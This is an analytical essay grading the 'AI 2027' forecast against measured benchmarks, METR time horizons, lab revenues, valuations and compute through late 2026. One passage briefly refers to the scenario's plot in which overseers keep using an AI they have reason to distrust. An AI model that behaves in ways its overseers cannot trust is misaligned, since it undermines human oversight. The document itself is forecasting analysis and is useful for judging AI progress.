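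Another reader disputed the grade on biological weapons. In the scenario, Agent-1 can give terrorists substantial help, and the graders considered this on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. The reader replied that the companies had done so as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for its stricter safeguards. The underlying studies tested whether AI improves novices' abilities, which falls short of showing that a novice could build a weapon.

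One commenter also pointed out a difference that the graders had left out. The commenter had understood from the scenario that OpenBrain would keep Agent-1 to itself for at least four months while making great progress, but estimated that real customers were getting the best coding agents about a month after the companies had them. The grader who answered agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. The difference matters because a short delay gives outsiders a better view of what the leading company can do, and much of the plot of *AI 2027* depends on outsiders not having that view.

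The clearest failure is the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese Communist Party unites the country's AI companies in one effort and makes acquiring compute a high priority. The graders said they were not experts on China but would probably have heard if this had happened. They still thought the chapter's 12% figure for China's share of compute was reasonable, though they lacked a good sense of the true amount.

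The security prediction failed because the graders counted AI agents as a threat, which the forecasters may not have had in mind. The scenario puts OpenBrain at SL3, a security level defined as protection against human attackers, specifically cybercrime syndicates and insider threats. The graders concluded that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against AI agents, though they allowed that security might be better for the narrower task of protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI.

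China's government and the companies' security have little influence on how fast AI learns to code, so these two misses barely affect the date of Automated Coder, but they matter more for what happens afterwards. In the scenario, the race with China is a large part of why OpenBrain's overseers are tempted to keep using an AI they have reason to distrust. If that part of the story does not happen, readers can infer little about which of the two endings is more likely from a slower version of the scenario's timeline.

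### Can one speed describe everything?

The pace of progress in the first grading varied widely between predictions. AI's speedup of research was moving at 17% of the scenario's pace, while METR's 80% time horizon was at 104% of one version of the scenario's trajectory. The formula gives an Automated Coder date of July 2035 from the first figure alone and December 2026 from the second. Nobody proposes using either figure alone, but an average is hard to interpret when it combines figures that imply dates more than eight years apart.

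The forecasters recognize part of this problem. In August, the research speedup was still far behind the other metrics, partly because of the lowered starting estimate. They wrote that a pace describes this metric less naturally than the others. If AI is improving as fast as they expected but from a lower starting point, stretching the whole calendar by the same factor would delay the milestone too much.

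An average also treats the metrics as interchangeable. Automating coding requires both capable models and enough chips to run them, so a delay in either delays the milestone, however far ahead the other is. OpenAI's valuation could fall by half without delaying the milestone, unless investors stopped paying for data centers. A better calculation would weight each metric by how much the milestone depends on it. Averaging by category partly does this, but it still gives every category the same weight.

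In November 2026, new evidence challenged the assumption that AI progress will continue at the same pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that METR had estimated Anthropic's AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that, if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

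On this measure, the world was about five months ahead of the scenario in November 2026. A little over 19 months after publication, it had reached a point that the scenario reaches after about 24, which is roughly 1.26 times the scenario's pace. In a regrade only three months earlier, the research speedup was still well behind schedule.

Some of the jump comes from better measurement. The earlier grades used the authors' own guesses about the speedup, while the new one uses METR's estimate for a single company. METR's range is also wide, and at its lower end the lead over the scenario would shrink or disappear. Still, a forecaster who extrapolated August's 75% pace would have expected reality to stay months behind the scenario for the rest of 2026. That expectation is least safe for the research speedup, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. A lead or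 a delay on this measure can therefore grow even if chips and revenue stay on schedule.

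## Benchmark scores and task time horizons

One of the clearest misses in the first grading was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI receives the code and a description of the problem, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project recorded a best score of 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The best score was only 81% at the end of the year, which was also lower than forecasters in a separate survey had expected.

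In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The company had examined 138 problems that its models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The flawed tests, which affect at least 82 problems, or 16% of the set, lower scores. A model that fixed every bug, but always in a way that these tests rejected, would score 84%, one point below the forecast. If Opus 4.1 failed all 82, it solved 89% of the sound problems. On the same assumption, a model scoring 72% would already have solved 86% of them, leaving little room for a 13-point rise. Leaked problems inflate scores, because a model that remembers a published fix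 can pass without being able to work it out.

The prediction still failed, because it was about the published score, which came in more than ten points lower than predicted. Forecasters who discard a miss when the benchmark proves defective should examine their successes just as closely, though they have less incentive to. The audit does make this miss weaker evidence about the pace of AI progress, since a score can stall because models stop improving or because few passable problems remain.

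AI came closer to the scenario's other benchmark forecasts. The scenario forecast a score of 65% by mid-2025 on OSWorld, the test of basic computer tasks. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, so AI reached that level about five months late. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% in February 2026, below the 80% forecast for that time. Opus 4.6 did better against the forecast of 85% on the hacking benchmark Cybench. Anthropic reported that it solved nearly all the tasks when given 30 attempts at each, but the scenario doesn't specify how many attempts its forecast allows. METR includes the tasks from RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering, in the suite it uses to measure time horizons.

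AI Futures Project says that, apart from time horizons, most of the benchmarks it now considers important did not exist when it wrote *AI 2027*.

### From a time horizon to a date

To calculate a horizon, METR has the AI attempt each task several times and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, which the horizon doesn't show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

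The timelines supplement to *AI 2027* turned these horizons into a forecast. Its main forecasters, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and estimated how long it would take to reach the level of a superhuman coder. Jurkovic set that level at a month and a half of human work, while Lifland set it at ten years because METR's tasks are simpler and tidier than an engineer's real job. The model then added a few months for superhuman coding to become cheap and shortened the total to account for AI speeding up research along the way. It ran many simulations with different values for its uncertain inputs.

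Each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and about the same to superexponential growth. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If H₀ is the starting horizon and T the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Under exponential growth with a doubling time of four months, a horizon of 15 minutes becomes 30 minutes after four months and an hour after eight. Superexponential growth is any growth faster than exponential. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes four months, the second 3.6 and the third 3.24. The table compares this version with exponential growth using these illustrative values, and leaves out the model's adjustments for cost and for faster research.

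| 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 16 months | 14 months |
| 250 hours (1.5 working months) | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20,000 hours (10 working years) | 16.3 | 65 months | 33 months |
| Unlimited | Infinitely many | Never | 40 months |

The exponential and superexponential curves are hard to tell apart for the first year. Later, the choice of curve matters more than the choice of threshold. Moving from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's adds 25 months on the exponential curve but only seven on the superexponential one. The superexponential curve reaches infinity after 40 months because its shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total (4 ÷ 0.1 = 40).

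There is a reasonable argument for accelerating growth in time horizons, even though an infinite horizon sounds absurd. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, but moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require new skills. Later doublings might therefore be easier. The argument does not establish how much easier they are, or when the acceleration begins.

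### titotal's critique

In 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long examination of the timelines model and its code. He thought the model's basic structure was highly questionable and that it had barely been tested against data. He also found that the written description misrepresented the code in places.

One of titotal's smaller objections was that every simulation began with a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own chart showed wide error bars. The forecasters also used a recent doubling time. METR had noted that horizons seemed to have grown faster over the previous year or so, but titotal argued that this might be noise or a temporary bump and that a forecast should use the long-term trend. He compared the trend to Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which has had many short periods of faster growth.

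titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve. Infinitely many curves are superexponential, so a forecaster has to justify choosing a particular one. titotal drew two, each with three adjustable parameters, that both fit METR's data closely. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months. Because the data could not show which was right, the forecast depended on the forecasters' prior beliefs about the curve's shape.

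The curve in the table supports his concern. If the starting horizon had been 60 times shorter, at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching 250 hours would take about 24 months longer under exponential growth. Under superexponential growth it would take less than seven months longer, and the curve would still reach infinity in month 40. The superexponential forecast therefore depends very little on the measurement of AI's present ability.

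Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He agreed with some points and told titotal he would make several changes to the model's write-up, but he disagreed on method and philosophy. He had also released an updated model in June, which titotal said resolved some of his objections but not most of them. In the online discussion, one commenter suggested that the forecast might describe a weaker superhuman coder, good only at tasks with clear feedback. A defender of the forecast replied that the milestone also requires messy, open-ended engineering, and that the model includes an adjustment meant to account for the difference, though it might be too small.

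Both sides could accept that the model formalizes its authors' beliefs. This is a legitimate use of a model, since it lets readers see which belief produces which date. But the simulation's output is not independent support for those beliefs, and a website full of charts makes it easy for readers to treat it that way.

Later measurements fit a single step to faster exponential growth better than they fit one long-term trend or the steadily accelerating curve. Early in 2026, titotal thought METR's exponential had held up well and the superexponential forecast had not. In January, METR (2026) published a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, on which the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. Growth had therefore sped up at least once. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of about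 3.6 months, or 110 days, on METR's newest suite. If the doubling time had kept shrinking by 10% with every doubling, it should have been clearly below 89 days by then. The comparison is rough, however, because the suite changed.

### The wrongly drawn curve

AI Futures Project made a separate mistake when it presented the model. Its graph of AI's expected time horizons showed a curve that rose faster at first than the model's simulations did. When it graded the scenario in February 2026, it compared METR's 80% horizon with both the published curve and a central trajectory, chosen from the simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as the central trajectory and 0.66 times as fast as the published curve.

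The same measurement can give both results because the two curves reach the measured horizon at different times. If the time elapsed is the nine months from April to December 2025, a pace of 1.04x means that the central trajectory reached the measured horizon after 9.4 months. A pace of 0.66x means that the published curve reached it after 5.9 months, in late September. With the formula from the August regrade, the 1.04x pace gives a date of December 2026 for Automated Coder, and the 0.66x pace gives November 2027, almost a year later.

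The right comparison depends on its purpose. A grade for the project's public claims should use the published curve, error included, because that is what readers saw in 2025. The model's own trajectory is better for adjusting the forecast, because it helps the authors check whether their reasoning was off. But graders have some freedom in choosing a central trajectory, since many simulated paths end in March 2027 and differ along the way. AI Futures Project reported both figures and added that its newer model, had it existed in April 2025, would have given a pace between the two.

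Being on pace at the end of 2025 was also a fairly easy test, because an accelerating curve is hardest to tell apart from other curves early on, and most of the growth on the central trajectory was still to come.

### Too few hard tasks

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails enough tasks. When a model solves nearly every task in the suite, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in the data move the crossing point a long way. Time Horizon 1.1 contained 228 tasks, and 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

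In February 2026, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". METR could tell that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models, but not by how much, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration that winter was real.

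Technical choices matter more as the suite runs out of hard tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. Changing the tasks in the move to Time Horizon 1.1 had a larger effect. It raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper although the models had not changed. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it posted a notice on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

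*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presented METR's new evaluations, which include much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of these. In one, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

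Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The longer tasks have therefore restored some room to measure further gains. Judgment is harder to measure this way because people must assess each answer and may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that require judgment to remain difficult to establish.

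### Three weeks or a year

AI Futures Project recorded two predictions for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The central trajectory of its original model gives about three working weeks, or 120 hours. A trajectory that the project constructed by hand in its later AI Futures Model gives about a working year, or 2,000 hours. Both describe progress at the speed of *AI 2027*, but the second figure is 17 times the first. If a model assumes that automating coding requires a longer horizon, it must also predict longer horizons at earlier dates, so the same scenario can be consistent with very different numbers.

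With about a month of 2026 left, METR's measurements were well short of both predictions. Claude Mythos Preview, from early in the year, had an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's chart. Reaching 120 hours from there would take 4.9 doublings, or nearly 18 months at 3.6 months each, which would be in the second half of 2027. The horizon reported for Astra, a working week, is closer, but it is unclear what success rate it refers to. If it is an 80% horizon, Astra was 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from the lower prediction. If it is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be several times shorter and the gap larger.

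In either case the horizon was no longer keeping up with the central trajectory as it had in 2025. The model expected growth to accelerate during 2026, and METR's data show it continuing at a roughly steady exponential rate. The prediction of a year looks far out of reach, since it is about 50 working weeks and would take more than five further doublings. (METR's estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic may foreshadow faster growth, but its newest horizons do not show it yet.)

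### Tasks from real research

Even an accurate time horizon on METR's tasks might be a poor guide to how useful AI is in a laboratory. Ramez Naam made this case in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November 2026, using data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. He estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data implied to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

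He compared these lengths with the 80% horizons that METR's tasks would suggest. METR had not tested all the models, so he inferred their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A five-point rise in the index had corresponded to roughly one doubling of the 80% horizon. The inferred horizons were about nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times the real-task figure, and about six hours at Google, 41 times the real-task figure. Naam estimated that the overestimate in *AI 2027* was more than 100-fold.

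He describes the *AI 2027* chart as predicting horizons of months by November 2026. The central trajectory predicts three weeks, so he may have used the faster curve, which the project had drawn incorrectly. Even with that corrected, the forecast would not describe real work accurately, because three working weeks is 450 times 16 minutes.

Naam's more serious criticism is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's real-task horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. Even a constant hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which AI would make up in two years at METR's recent rate, but a widening gap could delay automated coding much longer.

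However, the growth rate depends heavily on the chosen success rate. OpenAI counts a task as a success if the agent completes it without human intervention, and estimates how long the task would have taken a person. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the success rates in the first two rows of the table below. The other rows are rough estimates from fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

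| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 55 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's rate, while the 80% horizon barely grows. The 80% values are only rough estimates, because they lie far below the task lengths used to fit the curve. Agents improved a great deal on long tasks, and success now falls off less steeply as tasks get longer. Something other than length seems to cause many of the failures. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 69% of communication tasks, 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, and 25% of tasks in writing software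 for running models. Naam's choice of 80% is fair, because *AI 2027* used the same level, but it produces slower growth than the 50% level does.

METR had already warned against reading its horizons as a measure of real work. Its tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be scored by a computer. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, including that there are no other people or agents to coordinate with and that mistakes have mild consequences. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because the horizons rank models in a sensible order and AI's success on OpenAI's real tasks has also risen. But the list is a good reason not to equate a one-week horizon with a week of an employee's work.

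The two measures also use different people's times. METR times people who are new to a task, such as contractors, whereas an OpenAI researcher knows the code and the project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast as a newcomer. If OpenAI's researchers were ten times as fast, a task that METR counts as ten hours would count as one hour at OpenAI, and Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 times would shrink to about three and four times.

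OpenAI's set of tasks changes from month to month as well. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports the company's warning that employees may have given agents different kinds of work as the models improved. Their use of agents grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. The success rate would understate the models' improvement if researchers began to delegate harder or vaguer tasks, and overstate it if they had learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

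The levels of the two horizons are therefore not comparable, and a ratio of 33 has no exact meaning. But OpenAI's tasks are much closer to the work an Automated Coder would have to do. Lifland's original threshold of ten years, 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, allowed for a large gap of this kind. No fixed threshold can allow for a gap that keeps widening, and the published data cannot show whether this one is widening. OpenAI could find out by keeping a fixed sample of past research tasks and running each new model on it.

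## Revenue, company valuations and computing power

*AI 2027* gives its leading company annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for 2026. Anthropic probably passed the revenue figure around the middle of the year and had reached $81 billion by the end of October. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was worth more than about half the forecast valuation. The forecast of how many chips the leading company would have was close for 2025, but the forecast of how large a model it would train with them has become almost impossible to check.

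### Forecast and actual revenue

Anthropic's figures are the best documented because the company is preparing to go public and must file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports filed revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. Annualized revenue was $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) confirms that the $81 billion figure comes from an SEC filing.

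*Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Financial Times story whose revenue figure was within 1% of the one Anthropic later filed. The story also reported that Anthropic was profitable on an adjusted basis, whereas the filing showed an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter.

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that annualized revenue had topped $20 billion for 2025 (Fortune, 2026). For 2026, *OpenAI*, a profile by the private-company research site Sacra, gives revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, and annualized revenue of $40 billion in July. FutureSearch, the forecasting company that worked on the scenario's revenue figures, estimates annualized revenue of close to $50 billion at the end of September. The figure for OpenAI's full-year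 2025 revenue is less reliable because it comes from a wiki page, AI Agent Knowledge Base's *OpenAI Revenue and IPO*. Most of the valuations in the table come from Sacra and from PitchBook (2026), which also tracks private companies.

| Figure | *AI 2027* | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | Over $20 billion (company statement) | – |
| Revenue over 2025 | $14 billion | $13.1 billion (wiki) | – |
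| Annualized revenue, 2026 | $55 billion, end of year | About $50 billion, end of September (outside estimate) | $81 billion, end of October (filing) |
| Revenue over 2026 | $45 billion | $12.4 billion in six months (research site) | $33.2 billion in nine months (filing) |
| Valuation, 2025 | $500 billion in June, $1 trillion by end of year | $500 billion, October | $183 billion, September |
| Valuation, 2026 | $2.5 trillion | $840 billion in February, $1.25 trillion later | $380 billion in February, about $1 trillion sought in November |

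If the scenario's annualized revenue grows at a constant percentage rate from $18 billion to $55 billion during 2026 and continues at that rate, it reaches $81 billion in early May 2027, 25 months after the scenario's publication. Anthropic reached $81 billion in 19 months, about 1.3 times the scenario's pace. OpenAI's estimated $50 billion corresponds to about 1.1 times the scenario's pace.

OpenAI does less well against forecasts of full-year revenue, because rapid growth raises the annualized figure long before it raises the year's total. In 2025 it beat the forecast of annualized revenue but, if the wiki is right, fell just short of Dean's $14 billion for the year. The same may happen in 2026. OpenAI would have to take in $32.6 billion in the second half, or $65 billion annualized, to reach Dean's $45 billion. Anthropic needed only $11.8 billion in the last quarter, well below its third-quarter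 revenue.

OpenAI's management has mentioned annualized revenue of "$70 billion or more" by the end of 2026, but FutureSearch points out that management did not say whether this is gross or net. Gross revenue usually includes money that a company passes on to partners, and net revenue excludes it. If the $70 billion is gross, FutureSearch estimates that the net figure would be in the low to mid $60 billions, which would still exceed the scenario's figure.

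The scenario's revenue forecast also did better than a more cautious one from the same forecasters. For *AI 2027*, FutureSearch argued that the leading company could reach $100 billion of annual recurring revenue by mid-2027. A month after the scenario came out, FutureSearch (2025) forecast the real OpenAI's revenue. Its central estimate for mid-2027 was $39 billion, with an 80% chance of a result between $11 billion and $70 billion. OpenAI passed $39 billion about a year early, and FutureSearch now expects $95 billion by mid-2027.

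### Why valuations fell behind

In the February grading, OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation was rising at 44% of the scenario's pace. When *AI 2027* came out, OpenAI was worth $300 billion and had annualized revenue of roughly $8 billion, so its valuation was about 37 times its revenue. The scenario's figures imply a multiple of 56 at the end of 2025 and 45 a year later, but OpenAI's actual multiple had fallen to 25 by the end of 2025.

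The timing of the assessment made the gap look larger. A private company gets a new official valuation only when it or its shareholders sell shares, so the figure stays fixed for months and then jumps. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $840 billion in February 2026, just after the period the graders assessed. The scenario's valuation passes $840 billion in about mid-November 2025, so the new figure would have raised the pace from 44% to about two thirds.

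By the August regrade, revenue was further ahead of the scenario. A steady path between the scenario's year-end figures gives about $36 billion of annualized revenue and a valuation of $1.8 trillion in mid-August. OpenAI had reached $40 billion in July, and Anthropic averaged $68 billion over the third quarter. But OpenAI's valuation had barely moved since February. In July, PitchBook (2026) put it at 34.1 times net revenue of about $25 billion, or roughly $850 billion. That is about half the valuation on the scenario's path.

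One of the graders had thought in the spring that valuations were about on trend. The grader relied on secondary markets, where existing shareholders trade, and read the scenario's $1 trillion valuation as a figure for April 2026. But according to a footnote in the scenario, the company reaches that valuation during 2025.

In November Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion on annualized revenue of $81 billion, a multiple of 12. At the multiple of 45 in *AI 2027*, it would have been worth $3.6 trillion. The forecasters therefore underestimated how much customers would spend on AI and greatly overestimated how much investors would pay per dollar of revenue. Investors may expect growth to slow, or costs to absorb most of the revenue, since Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Either way, they do not seem to be pricing in the takeoff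 that *AI 2027* describes, though their expectations are only indirect evidence about AI itself.

### When the leading company changes

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In the first quarter, Anthropic took in $4.7 billion, calculated by subtracting the second and third quarters from its nine-month total, and OpenAI took in $5.7 billion. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion. The scenario's score now depends on which company is compared with OpenBrain.

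OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast in both 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's was far below it in 2025, with only about $2.6 billion in the first nine months, and far above it in 2026. A grader could track either company for both years or switch to whichever is larger. Switching means using OpenAI for 2025 and Anthropic for 2026, which gives the forecast the better available score each year. All three rules are defensible, but only if the grader picks one before seeing the results.

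Switching companies between measures combines Anthropic's revenue, the higher of two valuations and the computing power of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a combination no real company has. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has all three, and its revenue helps pay for the chips that produce its next model. Dean has OpenBrain spend $40 billion on compute in 2026, or 89% of its revenue. Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenBrain's, but it spent a smaller share on compute. Financial Express reported that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57% of revenue.

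A single stand-in also doesn't show total customer spending on AI. At the end of September, Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualized revenue of about $121 billion. The scenario gives no revenue for OpenBrain's rivals, so there is no forecast to compare with the combined figure.

### Chips, power and spending

In its first grading, AI Futures Project found compute growth mostly on pace. Estimates from Epoch AI allow a more detailed comparison. Epoch AI calculates chip numbers from financial reports and analysts' estimates because manufacturers seldom publish exact sales (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). For individual developers, it simulates many possible values and reports the median with a 90% confidence interval. The forecasts in the table come from Dean, except for the power figure, which comes from a footnote in the scenario.

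| Quantity | Forecast for 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute at the end of the year | 18 million H100e | Over 15 million H100e |
| Growth of the world's compute over the year | 2.1 times | About 3 times |
| Leading company's compute at the end of the year | 1.6 million H100e | 1.7 million H100e (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's share of the world's compute | 9% | About 11% |
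| Leading company's power use | 2 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts (OpenAI) |
| Share of the leading company's compute serving customers | 30% | About half (OpenAI) |

Dean's world total for the end of 2025 was too high, even though compute grew faster than he expected. A threefold rise to 15 million H100e means that the year began with about 5 million, while Dean had estimated 8.5 million. Part of the difference may come from which older chips each count includes. If Epoch AI's threefold growth rate continued through 2026, the total would be 45 million at the end of the year, above Dean's forecast of 40 million.

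The forecast for the leading company's compute is the most accurate of these. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was within about 10% of Dean's figure, and its plans for 2027 also match his forecast of about 10 gigawatts for that December. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects data-center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. The main text of *AI 2027* was less accurate than its supplement. It gives OpenBrain's network of data centers 2.5 million H100e in late 2025, about 50% more than OpenAI had.

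The spending forecasts are harder to grade. Dean forecast that the world would spend $400 billion on AI data centers in 2025 and $600 billion in 2026. Large technology companies do not report AI spending separately from their other investment, so Dean had to estimate the share of each company's announced budget that would go to AI servers, from 48% at Amazon to 70% at Microsoft. The scenario says that OpenBrain's data centers had cost $100 billion by late 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so much of the real construction cost appears in those companies' accounts.

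The August graders thought 12% was a reasonable figure for China's share of compute, but it remains a guess, partly because records of sales to China don't include smuggled chips, which supply a large part of the growth the scenario expects. The estimate also depends on what is counted. Dean put China's share of use at 14% at the end of 2024 by including computing power in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore that he thought Chinese companies were using. China's four largest internet companies owned 9%.

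### The largest training run

In the scenario, Agent-0 is trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, and Agent-1 with four times as much by February 2026. At the time of the first grading, AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It called its uncertainty "extremely wide" and could not rule out a larger run, because companies disclose so little about training.

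In his supplement, Dean thought OpenAI's 2024 computing budget was consistent with one large run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using 100,000 H100s for four months. If GPT-4.5 was about that size and nothing larger followed, Agent-0 used three times as much compute as the largest real model, and Agent-1 used 13 times as much.

OpenAI had enough chips by the end of 2025 for a training run the size of Agent-1's. Under Dean's efficiency assumptions, 40% of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents could produce the required 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in under eight months. If OpenAI did no such run, the forecasters were wrong about how it would use its chips rather than how many it would have.

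Even if companies disclosed all their training compute, graders might still disagree about whether a model had used as much as Agent-0, because companies now keep training the same model. AI Futures Project thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of one base model, although OpenAI has not confirmed this. A grader could count only the latest round of training or add up all the rounds since the base model. Dean adds them up for Agent-3, which starts from Agent-2 and receives another 10²⁸ FLOP. Under that method, a model's total can exceed Agent-0's even if no single round used that much compute.

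The forecast sizes of Agent-0 and Agent-1 can therefore no longer be checked against public data, and the same will be true of Agent-2's 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in March 2027 unless companies start to publish such figures. Most of Dean's forecasts of how the leading company divides its compute can't be checked either. Outsiders can estimate the split between research and serving customers, but not whether research experiments took 5% in 2025 or synthetic training data took 20%. A stock market listing will not help much, because listed companies must report their revenue but not the compute used for each model.

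This loss matters because larger training runs are one of the two sources of progress in *AI 2027*, along with better algorithms. METR's time horizons were roughly on schedule at the end of 2025. If AI got that far without the larger runs, algorithms and additional training of existing models contributed more than the scenario forecast. But if one company trained a much larger model in secret, the scenario's account of progress could still be right.

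### What revenue shows about capability

The strongest argument for using revenue to track AI progress is that customers lose money if they misjudge a product. Leaked test problems can raise a benchmark score, but a business won't renew a contract because of them. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 950 a year earlier. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before.

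AI Futures Project found that the leading company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability. It uses this relationship in its later model but lists reasons to distrust it, including changes in profit margins and in how much compute a company reserves for customers.

The difference in revenue growth between OpenAI and Anthropic supports this caution, because two companies with similar technology would not diverge this much if capability alone determined revenue. AI Futures Project judged the leading American companies to be at most two months apart at the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, while OpenAI's annualized revenue grew about 2.5 times between December and September.

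The 2025 revenue forecast came true, but OpenAI used much more compute to serve customers than OpenBrain does in Dean's figures. In those figures, OpenBrain has an average of 1 million H100e, uses 30% of them to serve customers and earns $14 billion, or about $47,000 for each H100e serving customers. OpenAI had a similar average amount of compute but used about half for customers, so its $13.1 billion comes to roughly $26,000 for each H100e serving customers. This makes the match in revenue less impressive, though the difference does not measure the quality of the models, because some of OpenAI's compute served people who pay nothing.

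Revenue can understate AI progress as well as overstate it, because prices are falling. The scenario cites an estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability drops about 50-fold a year. When a company charges less for the same work, its customers can get much more done without its revenue rising.

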